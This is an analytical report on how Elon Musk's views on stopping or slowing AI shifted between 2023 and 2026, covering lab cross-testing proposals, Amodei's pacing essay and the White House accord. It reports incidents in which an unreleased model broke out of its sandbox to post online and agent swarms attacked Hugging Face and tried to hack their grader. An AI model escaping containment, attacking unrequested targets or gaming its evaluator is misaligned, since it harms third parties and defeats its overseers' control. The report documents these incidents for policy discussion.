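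There is no sign in Musk's own figures that he had come to think AI was safer, which could have explained why he changed his mind about the stop button.

Musk gave his best-known estimate of the risk from AI in October 2024 at an investment summit in Riyadh. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that he said AI was "most likely going to be great", with perhaps a 10 to 20% chance that it "goes bad". He also called AI a significant existential threat. He did not define "goes bad", which could mean anything from mass unemployment under hostile machines to extinction.

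According to Minton Beddoes, Musk gave the same range of 10 to 20% on Texas senator Ted Cruz's podcast in 2025, this time for the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity. Killer robots are only one way for AI to go badly, so that chance should be lower than the chance of a bad outcome of any kind. Either his estimate of the risk had gone up or, more likely, he uses the range loosely to mean that the danger is serious but a good outcome is more probable.

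In March 2026 he appeared by video at Diamandis's Abundance Summit. In Moonshots' *Elon Musk* (2026), he says the future is "probably 80% likely, maybe more likely to be great". That leaves a chance of 20% or a little less that the future is not great, which almost exactly matches his estimate from Riyadh, though the 80% figure sounds far more cheerful than his earlier numbers. The remainder is not quite a P(doom), because some of it could be futures that are merely disappointing. He also warned the audience against complacency.

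In July 2026 Musk gave no number, only "not zero". He had used nearly the same words at the launch of xAI and again in Riyadh. Both 1% and 90% are "not zero", so his refusal to repeat his earlier estimate of 10 to 20% is no evidence that it had fallen.

Musk was already hopeful about abundance in November 2023, when he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI would most likely have a positive effect and create "a future of abundance where there is no scarcity". Fortune (2023) also reports that he then warned of a "magic genie problem", because stories about genies that grant wishes usually end badly.

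This makes his stated reason for not pressing the stop button rather puzzling. He told The Economist that people probably shouldn't press it because abundance was the most likely outcome. But in July 2023 he had also thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, and he would have paused AI anyway. A one-in-five or even one-in-ten chance of disaster is plenty of reason to pause a technology that will probably turn out well. He needed to explain in 2026 why that risk no longer outweighed the benefits of going ahead.

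One possible answer, based on the February interview, is that Musk had come to count fewer outcomes as disasters. He told Patel that he was "not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about", and that the important thing was consciousness. He said it would be good if intelligence spread into the universe, "ideally" including human intelligence. thezvi concluded that Musk would still prefer humans to survive but was "not all that torn up about it".

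That is a harsh reading. Musk said in the same answer that he was "very pro-human" and wanted to ensure that humans were "along for the ride". He also told The Economist in July that AI should want people to be happy and prosper. But if he now sees some value in a future that belongs to AI alone, the same odds of losing humanity would give him less reason to stop.

### Deciding to be cheerful

Musk's mood changed more than his forecasts did. At the launch of Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, he asked whether AI would be bad or good for humanity and said it would most likely be good. According to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, he then said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad, and added: "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

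This is very close to "enjoy the ride", which he said a year later. He meant only that he would find a bad outcome interesting to watch, not that it was unlikely or acceptable. He also said that the speed of progress was "in some ways a little terrifying". That same year he said that one could face AI as a spectator or a participant, and that he preferred to participate. Both roles assume that AI is coming, but he could take either and still wish that it came more slowly, as he told Miller that December.

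In January 2026 he told Diamandis that he had been "quite pessimistic about it" but had "decided to be fatalistic and look on the bright side of life". It is unclear what "it" was, and he may have meant the economy as much as AI, since they had just been discussing the national debt and competition from China. The phrase is presumably also a joke, from the song that men on crosses sing at the end of Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. He used a shorter version for his "philosophical conclusion" in July.

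It was Diamandis, not Musk, who said on that podcast that AI had "no on-off switch", just after Blundin objected that AI was "not a force of nature". Musk responded by calling AI and robotics a "supersonic tsunami", so he seems to have sided with Diamandis.

Musk has said openly that he chose this optimism. In January he said that an optimist who is wrong has a better quality of life than a pessimist who is right. In March he said that Diamandis had influenced him, that he had been "dwelling a little too much on the negative stuff", and that he had "just decided to be more optimistic". This is reasonable advice for someone who can do nothing about a danger, since worrying would only make him miserable, but it is poor advice for anyone who could still do something, because misplaced optimism might keep him from acting. Whether Musk's optimism makes sense therefore depends largely on whether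 it is true that AI cannot be stopped.

### How much changed in July 2026

There is strong evidence that Musk's claim that AI cannot be stopped is an old one. He made it plainly to different audiences in July 2023 and December 2025, and said something weaker in 2018. A statement between those dates that governments or labs could realistically halt AI would count against this. His optimism about China comes closest, but he was talking about regulation.

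The evidence that he newly doubts whether anyone should stop AI is weaker. An earlier remark that he would not stop AI even if he could would suggest the doubt is not new. None of the statements above goes that far, although his argument about bankruptcy has pointed that way since January. A later statement that he would still slow AI down would suggest that July's sentence reflected a passing mood.

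Musk was also answering a different question each time. In 2023 he wanted to pause the most advanced AI, in December 2025 he wanted to slow AI and robotics, and in July 2026 he doubted whether to press a stop button. A pause ends and a slowdown still allows progress, but pressing a stop button might mean giving up abundance for good. Someone could consistently want AI to go slower and refuse to stop it permanently. Musk did not say in any of these statements that he wanted to stop it permanently, so he may not have reversed himself.

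Another sentence from July does support a change. In December he said, "If I could, I would certainly slow down AI". In July he told The Economist, "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't." He still denied having the power, but he no longer said he wanted to slow AI down, and "even if I wanted to" implies that he did not want to stop it. People use that phrase loosely, so it adds only a little to the evidence from the hedged sentence about the stop button.

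His statements are also an imperfect guide to his beliefs. Mowshowitz calls him an "unreliable narrator" who often says things that are plainly false. Musk said in July that his feelings about AI could swing within a day, and The Economist's article introduces his decision to look on the bright side with the words "For now".

Most likely, Musk's regret about AI's speed faded between December 2025 and July 2026, while his estimate of the odds of disaster and his belief that nobody could prevent it stayed about the same. He had previously said he would "certainly" slow AI down, so this is a real change, but it falls well short of a settled view that AI should not be stopped.

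## What did he propose instead of stopping?

Although Musk said nobody could stop AI, in the same interview he urged the leading labs to test each other's new models before release, and to start "immediately". When Minton Beddoes said people kept telling her that a system like this had to exist within six months, he replied that six months was a long time. His urgency suggests that he was not entirely fatalistic about AI.

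### How the testing would work

Musk wanted to begin with a regular call among the leading labs about safety and security problems. In the full interview, he first suggested a call every few weeks, and later every week or two. He also proposed giving rival labs a week or two to test any new frontier model before its release. He meant models far more intelligent than anything already available, so minor updates would presumably be exempt. The maker would keep the model, while its rivals would send it questions and tasks through an API, the interface software developers use to access a model over the internet, and report any harmful effects they found.

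Musk said that, as a last step, the labs should tell the government if they judged a model very dangerous, and should ask it to limit the release if the model's maker was doing nothing about the danger. Later in the conversation he mentioned only the second case. He thought the Chinese labs should probably take part too, because Kimi K3, a new model from China's Moonshot AI, was getting close to Anthropic's Fable, which he considered the smartest model available. According to The Economist's write-up, the labs would flag risks to both Washington and Beijing.

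Musk preferred rivals to officials as judges of whether a model was fit for release, because he thought officials without deep technical knowledge would find it hard to tell. In his view, people who build frontier models would know what problems to look for and would gain from finding them. His example was Mythos, the Anthropic model that Fable derives from. He said that Amazon, not the government, noticed that Mythos posed cybersecurity risks and then called the White House. But Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it is not quite an example of a hostile rival.

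Musk compared his plan to the Motion Picture Association, the trade group of the big American film studios, which rates films by their suitability for children. The comparison is awkward because the association pays a board of parents to rate films, rather than having studios rate one another's. Film-makers can also release films without a rating. The association's system is closer to the standing, industry-funded body that Demis Hassabis had just proposed for AI.

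### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his proposal in an essay on 14 July 2026, six days before Musk recorded the interview. Musk said the two had talked for a few hours beforehand and that he had recommended mutual testing as the quickest first step. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Musk also publicly called the essay "a thoughtful framework overall".

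In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggested that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. It would be based on FINRA, the private authority that polices American stockbrokers, which the industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. The body's experts would then test that model for hacking skills, help with biological weapons, deception and attempts to get round safeguards. In time they would write their own secret tests, so that labs could not train their models to pass them.

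| | Musk | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Rival labs | A standards body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Time before release | One or two weeks | Up to 30 days |
| Who could block a release? | A government, if the maker ignored a danger | At first nobody; later, a model would have to pass to enter the US market |
| Chinese labs | Would test and be tested | Their frontier models could fall under the same rules |
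| Slower development | Not part of the plan | The body could coordinate a slowdown |

The last row is directly relevant to Musk's claim that AI cannot be stopped. Hassabis wrote that the body could, if necessary, coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs", which is a form of pacing. Musk called the proposal a good starting point but did not say whether he thought such a slowdown was possible.

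The main advantage of Musk's plan is speed. A handful of companies could hold a call next week, while a new regulator needs money, staff and political backing. Hassabis wanted his proposed watchdog running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The two plans are compatible, since Musk said his could "evolve to more than that over time".

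Musk wanted less from governments than the other three lab chiefs did. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favoured a federal agency that could block a model from its first day, like America's aviation regulator. Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2023 Musk had wanted an independent referee, but he now proposed that the labs oversee one another.

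### What the labs already shared

Much of what Musk wanted from the regular call already existed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the members signed in March 2025 to share information about risks. They exchange details of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), attempts to break into their models, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. xAI was not a member at the time of the interview, but the Forum had announced in its *Progress Update* that it would try sharing with frontier AI companies outside its membership, so Musk could start there.

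The testing would have been new because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, the Forum's members do not share unreleased models with one another. Some labs do give governments early access. The US government has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI agreed to early access on 5 May 2026, according to The AI Track's *Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI Join US Government AI Model Testing*. That was eleven weeks before Musk told The Economist that officials would struggle to judge the models.

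He had some grounds for doubting them. The government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lost its director that July after about three months, Kahn reports. The administration had already dropped its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. But these problems could equally be a reason to staff the centre properly.

Musk said the government should have the power to hold back a model. According to Axios, Washington had done this in June, when it froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure.

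### Would rivals be fair?

Musk was counting on rivals wanting to find fault, but the same motive would tempt them to exaggerate. If Google were about to release a model much better than Grok, xAI's testers would gain from a delay whether or not the model was dangerous. Google could ask them to demonstrate each fault, which would rule out invented ones, but the two companies could still disagree about whether a real fault was serious enough to justify waiting. The government would then have to settle the dispute, leaving the hardest decisions to the officials Musk thought least able to make them.

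Rivals might also be too lenient. The same few labs would review each other repeatedly, and each would know that a harsh verdict could bring one in return. FINRA's own staff do its policing, yet when it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year, while a consulting firm that Kahn cites found at least 13 that qualified. Musk also had leverage over Anthropic, one of the testers. Earlier in July he said he would never cut Anthropic off in a way that hurt it badly, "even as a competitor", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). This implies that he could, so Anthropic might hesitate to condemn Grok.

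When Musk raised a similar plan in September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, he suggested that labs would heed a rival's red flag because "the liability in that case would be enormous" if they released the model anyway. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, points out that a company that lets rivals test its models creates a written record of known dangers, which it could avoid by staying out. Liability would therefore make testing more effective but discourage labs from volunteering for it.

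A tester could also copy the model it tests. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a week of API access might yield plenty of them. Musk assured Minton Beddoes that the labs would not have to hand over their models, but that would not prevent distillation. The risk would be greatest with the Chinese labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already using the Forum to detect Chinese companies distilling their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Musk's plan would give those companies access before anyone else.

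Antitrust law is another obstacle. The United States bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal among rivals over when one of them may launch a product could look like one. Musk's version is milder because the rivals would only advise. The Forum says it shares information while complying with antitrust law, but that information is about threats, not unreleased products. One advantage of Hassabis's proposed body is that government supervision would probably make a testing scheme easier to defend.

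Trust was also a problem, since a week before the interview Musk and Altman were accusing each other of scamming investors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Musk told Minton Beddoes that "if we have to talk, we'll talk", but only after going over his grievance about OpenAI's turn to profit. He was warmer about Anthropic, saying nobody he had met there had set off his "evil detector".

### A delayed release is not a slowdown

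Even if every lab tested fairly, the plan would hardly slow AI down. A lab could keep training its next model while rivals examined the current one, and could use both internally. Musk believed Anthropic had Mythos ready in February and said the company "certainly" had something much better by July. Under his plan, rivals would not see that better model until Anthropic was about to release it.

Some of the most alarming incidents that summer involved models still in the lab. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins from its own evaluations. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to post a result on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but was running in an environment that blocked access to the wider internet. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in that environment, then got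 out and posted the result. A check before release would have come too late for any of these. The regular call might have helped more, by letting Hugging Face learn sooner whose agent had attacked it.

For models like Kimi K3, though, even a week of testing before release could matter a great deal. Moonshot publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and modify it, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

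### What came of it

OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to doing what Musk described. In the summer of 2025 they tested each other's publicly available models and published the results. Ehsan, who relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting, says they later reached the contract stage of a deal on mutual safety tests, then abandoned it for unknown reasons. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the story in September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Musk was still proposing cross-testing that month, so his July appeal had evidently not produced a working scheme.

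Hassabis's idea got further. The White House drafted an order for a self-regulatory body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the order stalled. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to create a body without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes a body that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had spelled out how it would enforce the standards. As of late September it was still a plan, with a launch hoped for by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and xAI was not among the three companies behind it.

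### An AI that seeks the truth

Musk also hoped that his "maximally truth-seeking" AI would need less policing. He presented this to The Economist as an intuition, but he had given a reason on Fox News in 2023, saying that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it.

But finding something interesting is different from caring about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, an AI could learn every truth about human suffering without aiming to prevent it. Musk's own comparison between humans and chimpanzees illustrates this. Humans find chimpanzees fascinating, yet for decades researchers infected captive ones with hepatitis to learn about the disease. A curious AI might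 also need only a few humans to study.

Musk also wants people to teach AI to care about humanity, which makes his hope more plausible. But then the caring would protect people, and the truth-seeking would contribute little. Truth-seeking would not guarantee honesty, because an AI could be eager to learn the truth and still lie to the people testing it.

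## Did he keep to this position after July 2026?

Musk mostly kept to this position. He said again that he could not stop AI and that abundance was the most likely result. But on 12 September he endorsed a call from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow AI down. That is consistent with his claim to The Economist that AI cannot be stopped, but less consistent with his advice to enjoy the ride.

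On 22 July, two days after telling Minton Beddoes that the singularity was about ten years away, he posted "We are in the Singularity". OpenAI's disclosure may have changed his mind, but more likely he uses the word loosely, sometimes for the arrival of superintelligence and sometimes for the period before it. The post is about how far AI has come and doesn't address whether anyone could or should stop it. If he meant it literally, it weakens his case for not pressing the stop button, because he says nobody knows what comes after the singularity.

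### Amodei's essay

The call for a slowdown came from Amodei (2026), in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* of 12 September. He wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He expected progress to seem fast even at the slower pace.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He worried that in six to twelve months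 such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Banks already work with embedded supervisors in a similar way.
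2. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei said that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify that everyone complied.

Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access, without waiting for its rivals. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) led with this promise, the only one of the three steps that a single company could take alone.

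Amodei distinguished pacing from a pause, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the labs would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considered the models of 2026 far better subjects. He believed that even an extra year or two, spent on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. Musk, who would soon agree with Amodei, had signed the 2023 letter that Amodei thought had come too early.

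### "Dario is right"

Altman replied on X shortly afterwards, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Musk then wrote, "Dario is right." *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026), a Yahoo News story from the same day, reported that the heads of three of the world's top AI companies now believed the industry needed to slow down.

That is the natural reading of Musk's reply, since slowing down was the essay's main point and its title. But Musk, unlike Altman, did not say what he agreed with. He could have been endorsing the warning about swarms, the general wish for a slower pace or all three steps, including an agreement with China. He did not promise that xAI would train its models more slowly or let evaluators in. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted him among those who had asked the industry to slow down, although he had only seconded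 the request.

Self-interest does not easily explain the reply. Musk considered Anthropic the leader in AI, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also said the company was winning the race. A rule that slowed only the most advanced models would have given xAI a chance to catch up. But a rule that held every lab to the same rate of progress would have kept xAI behind, and xAI, which had received a failing grade for safety in July, would not have welcomed embedded evaluators. He gave up nothing by posting the reply, which is the main reason not to give it too much weight.

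### Trump's rejection

President Trump dismissed the idea the next day at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the dire warnings exaggerated and said "negative forces" were making claims about things that would not happen. According to Stanciuc, he also told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. On Monday 14 September, he said that all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports. He also belittled Amodei, according to Chitwood's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (2026).

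Trump's main reason was China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that he sees AI as a contest between the United States and China, and light regulation as the way to win it. She also describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and thinks major safety laws or global cooperation are unlikely until something goes seriously wrong.

This seriously set back the plan Musk had just endorsed, because the labs needed government support to agree on limits and only governments could negotiate with China. Trump did not reject the whole plan. That same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But a hotline lets the two governments warn each other about accidents without requiring either to slow down.

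Musk does not appear to have answered Trump directly. He could have cited the president's refusal as proof that nobody can slow AI, or criticised it as a mistake. These responses are quite different, because Trump had said that the United States should not slow down, rather than that it was unable to.

### The accord

On 29 September, a little over two weeks later, Musk sat beside Trump at a White House lunch for technology leaders. Voters were increasingly pressing lawmakers to curb or slow AI, and OpenAI had just admitted that its agents had accessed the websites of three federal agencies. Trump wanted the industry to regulate itself, according to *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express.

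The lunch produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Musk signed for xAI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during both training and use, with particular attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats
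- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This is close to the regular call between labs that Musk had proposed in July, so he got part of what he wanted within ten weeks, at least on paper. He did not get testing by rivals, because the accord assigns outside checks to auditors, who are more like the independent referee he had asked for in 2023.

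None of this has legal force. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The four layers don't limit how fast a lab may advance. xAI's promise at Seoul in 2024 went further in that respect, because it could have required the lab to stop developing a model. The accord's advantage is that it calls for checks by someone outside the company.

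Musk's signature doesn't show that he had dropped his support for a slowdown, since Amodei also signed and told reporters that the accord was only "a start". But Musk's remarks that day were much closer to his position in July than to his position on 12 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* that he told reporters outside the West Wing that the most likely result of AI and robots was an "age of abundance". He promised everyone in the world better medical care than he gets himself. A reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk answered that jobs had always changed, and recalled the buildings full of people who once calculated bank interest by hand.

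In the Economist interview, he had used the same forecast to explain not pressing the stop button. Believing it is compatible with wanting AI to come more slowly, as he did in December 2025, but beside a president who had just rejected a slowdown, he talked only about the benefits.

### An August interview, heard in October

On 20 October, a podcast called The Builders opened with a long conversation between Musk and its host, Walter Isaacson, who wrote a 2023 biography of him. It came out five weeks after Musk agreed with Amodei, but he recorded it on 6 August, according to ifeng's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese report. Musk seems in the conversation to have given up on slowing AI. Because of the recording date, this is evidence of what he thought two weeks after the Economist interview was released, and does not show whether he changed his mind after 12 September.

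Isaacson asked Musk how he judged the threat from AI, given that he had gone from calling for a pause to training his own large models. In the edited Chinese version in 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Musk answered that the risk to human survival remained and that he had never denied it. But he said that no individual could halt the worldwide race, and that he could either watch from outside or take part. He preferred to take part because it was more meaningful and might let him correct the course of AI from within.

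This repeats what he said in 2025 about being a participant rather than a spectator, but with a better reason. In July he had described joining the club as an alternative to being sad, whereas in August he said that joining might do some good. That is an old argument for building AI, and it was also his argument for founding OpenAI. 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈* presents the whole conversation against the background of an irony, that his own efforts had sped up AI.

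Taken literally, the remark about individuals leaves room for governments or for the labs acting together, the groups Amodei's plan relied on. But Musk was speaking English, and an edited translation is a poor basis for so fine a distinction. Isaacson himself took a similar idea from his conversations with AI's builders. In EconTalk's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026), an interview from November, he discusses why they feel trapped in a race that none of them can pause, though people who feel that way might welcome someone who could stop it for all of them.

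Musk also returned to the question of control. The headline of a Turkish report, Haber Aktüel's *Yapay Zeka Kendi Kendini Kontrol Edecek* (2026), means roughly that AI will control itself. Judging by the Chinese accounts, this seems to refer to an extended version of his comparison with chimpanzees. Musk repeated his view that people would not stay in charge of a far more intelligent AI, but added that such an AI might have little interest in ruling people, just as people mostly leave chimpanzees in the forest alone. The comparison is less reassuring than he seems to have intended, because people have destroyed much of that forest without wanting to rule chimpanzees.

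He still proposed a curious, truth-seeking AI as the remedy, but he added a new argument for it. He said that training a model to accept two contradictory statements as true could drive it mad, citing HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL was ordered to take the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and it satisfied both orders by planning to deliver them dead. HAL's trouble came from conflicting orders rather than false beliefs, so the story is a better argument for giving an AI consistent instructions than for making it seek the truth.

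He gave one reason for optimism that was not fatalistic. According to 虎嗅网, he worried that a superintelligence trained on many stories in which AI destroys humanity might absorb their hostility, so people in technology should offer it a more hopeful picture of the future. If he is right, optimism could make AI slightly safer, and his own public optimism would be less resigned than "enjoy the ride" suggests. He did not give this reason to The Economist.

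In the English-language preview, Musk told Isaacson that his time cutting government spending had shown there was "no way we were gonna solve the deficit from within the government", as Allen (2026) reported in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*. He had been making the same argument since January. He now estimated that AI without robots would raise the world's output by 20 to 30%, or about $30 trillion, with far larger gains once robots could do physical work.

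News outlets kept running headlines about the interview for weeks. On 2 December, ifeng presented Musk's chimpanzee comparison as a startling prophecy, nearly four months after he made it.

### Can he want AI slowed but not stopped?

Amodei argues both against stopping AI development and for slowing it down. In his November essay he wrote that he continued to think "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build AI first, that the benefits were great, and that he believed people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Musk had made the same two claims in July, but with hedges. Amodei also wanted AI development to slow down, and his proposals for American law included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. So Musk could say in September that Amodei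 was right without taking back anything he had told The Economist about stopping AI.

Musk could also easily have wanted a slowdown without expecting one when he said "Dario is right." He had wanted a pause in 2023 and a slowdown in December 2025 without expecting either.

This conflicts with other things Musk said in July. He had told Minton Beddoes that all roads seemed to lead to the acceleration of AI, whereas Amodei's plan depends on labs and governments being able to choose their speed. Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what people do. Musk partly agrees, since he had said that people can try to make a bad outcome less likely. But he had also said he would board a rocket with a 10 to 20% chance of blowing up if nothing could be done about it. If Amodei is right, people should first ask for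 more time to reduce the risk.

Musk's September reply also makes it less likely that he had stopped regretting AI's speed by July. His regret may have faded and then returned after a summer of alarming incidents. Or he may have felt it all along, and The Economist interviewed him when he was cheerful, which would fit his remark that he could go from exhilaration to terror in a single day. The three-word reply is too short to show which explanation is right. A promise to slow xAI if its rivals also slowed down would be much better evidence of what he wants.

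## How did commentators read the shift?

Commentators who tried to explain Musk's cheerfulness in July 2026 mostly pointed to his business interests, his rivals or his habit of saying things that had no consequences for him. Others thought his timing was unlucky, or that he had said it all before. Each reading fits part of the record. But his remark in December 2025 that he would "certainly" slow AI down if he could is hard to explain under most of them, because by then he already owned an AI company, had rivals and believed that nobody could stop AI.

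### His financial interest

In its article on the interview, The Economist called Musk's decision to look on the bright side "a choice that conveniently serves his own interests". Musk expects AI and robots to take over most work. His companies are building both, and he plans to power the AI with data centres in space.

Musk also had new shareholders to think about, because SpaceX had listed its shares a little over five weeks before he recorded the interview. The company's value rose to $2.6 trillion within days, then fell to $1.6 trillion, a fifth below its value when trading began. In the full interview, Minton Beddoes told him that SpaceX's prospectus for investors made it look as though AI would bring in the overwhelming share of the company's revenue, and he did not dispute it.

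SpaceX's own forecast shows how much of its future depends on AI. According to figures quoted by the blogger dshr (2026) in *Portents Of Doom*, the company estimated its total addressable market, or what all its possible customers might spend, at $28.5 trillion. That is not far short of the yearly output of the United States. AI applications for businesses made up $22.7 trillion, or about 80%. The blogger thinks the forecast is wildly implausible, and it probably is. But it still shows what Musk stands to lose, since most of the market he described to investors might never appear if someone stopped AI development.

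The timing fits this reading fairly well, since his regret about AI's speed seems to have faded in the months when SpaceX absorbed xAI and listed its shares. But he had a large stake in AI well before that. In October 2024 he was raising billions of dollars for xAI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, yet he told investors in Riyadh that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of going bad.

Musk also said several things in July that someone promoting his shares would have left out. He called Anthropic's Fable "clearly the smartest model" and said there was a good chance that Chinese companies would lead AI at some point. He predicted that money would not matter in 2036. When Minton Beddoes doubted that his shareholders agreed, he conceded that they would need money "between now and then". These remarks don't threaten his interest in AI continuing, but they suggest that he wasn't simply giving a sales pitch.

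Self-interest is also too easy an explanation, because commentators can use it to explain alarm as readily as optimism. A BBC report carried by the Bosnian newspaper Oslobođenje, *'Uživajte u vožnji'* (2026), mentions the suspicion that OpenAI gains from making its products look powerful before its own planned listing. If a frightening disclosure and a soothing interview can both be good for business, no one can tell from the motive alone which to expect.

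Musk would profit if nobody stopped AI, but he may still be right that nobody can. In *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that Musk and the investor Vinod Khosla both have deep financial stakes in AI. Those stakes don't dictate their opinions, since Khosla drew a more guarded conclusion than Musk. Lichtenberg quotes him as writing that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Khosla fears that without government action a small elite will thrive while everyone else faces economic instability.

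Musk's September endorsement of Amodei's call for a slowdown also had financial implications. Prior (2026), in *Musk Backs Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, framed it around what it meant for Tesla and xAI. In May the technology analyst Ben Thompson had argued that xAI was in a race it could not fund, and that its real advantage was in serving Musk's other companies, according to a digest in AI the News That's Fit to Prompt, *Ben Thompson* (2026). If Thompson is right, a slower race would cost Musk less, which makes a selfish motive somewhat more plausible, although limits on every lab would also have kept xAI behind.

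### A competitor who can't stop alone

The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 gave a more sympathetic explanation in *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), which was that Musk joined the race because stopping on his own would achieve nothing. It described his attitude as optimism with a sense of fatalism, and said he thought it best to be on the inside, where he might influence AI's direction.

In July Musk gave only the first half of that argument. He said one could be sad or join the club, and, apparently in his own words, "You can't beat them, join them." Two weeks later, in the conversation with Isaacson that 虎嗅网 published, he added that joining would let him steer. 华尔街见闻 had gone beyond what he said in July, but seems to have guessed his reasoning correctly.

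Other lab heads reason the same way. *Artificially incautious*, published in The Economist in July 2025, described them as all convinced that others would press ahead if their own firm or country paused. They also believed that most of the benefits would go to whoever made the breakthrough first, a further reason to hurry. This reasoning can explain why Musk builds AI without reference to his character or finances.

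The same logic does not explain Musk's claim about the stop button. A competitor who continues only because the others would continue should welcome a button that stops everyone at once. Musk instead said that perhaps nobody should press it, and gave abundance as the reason. The trapped-competitor reading was meant to explain the interview, but it better fits his statements of July 2023 and December 2025, when he wished he could slow AI, and his September endorsement.

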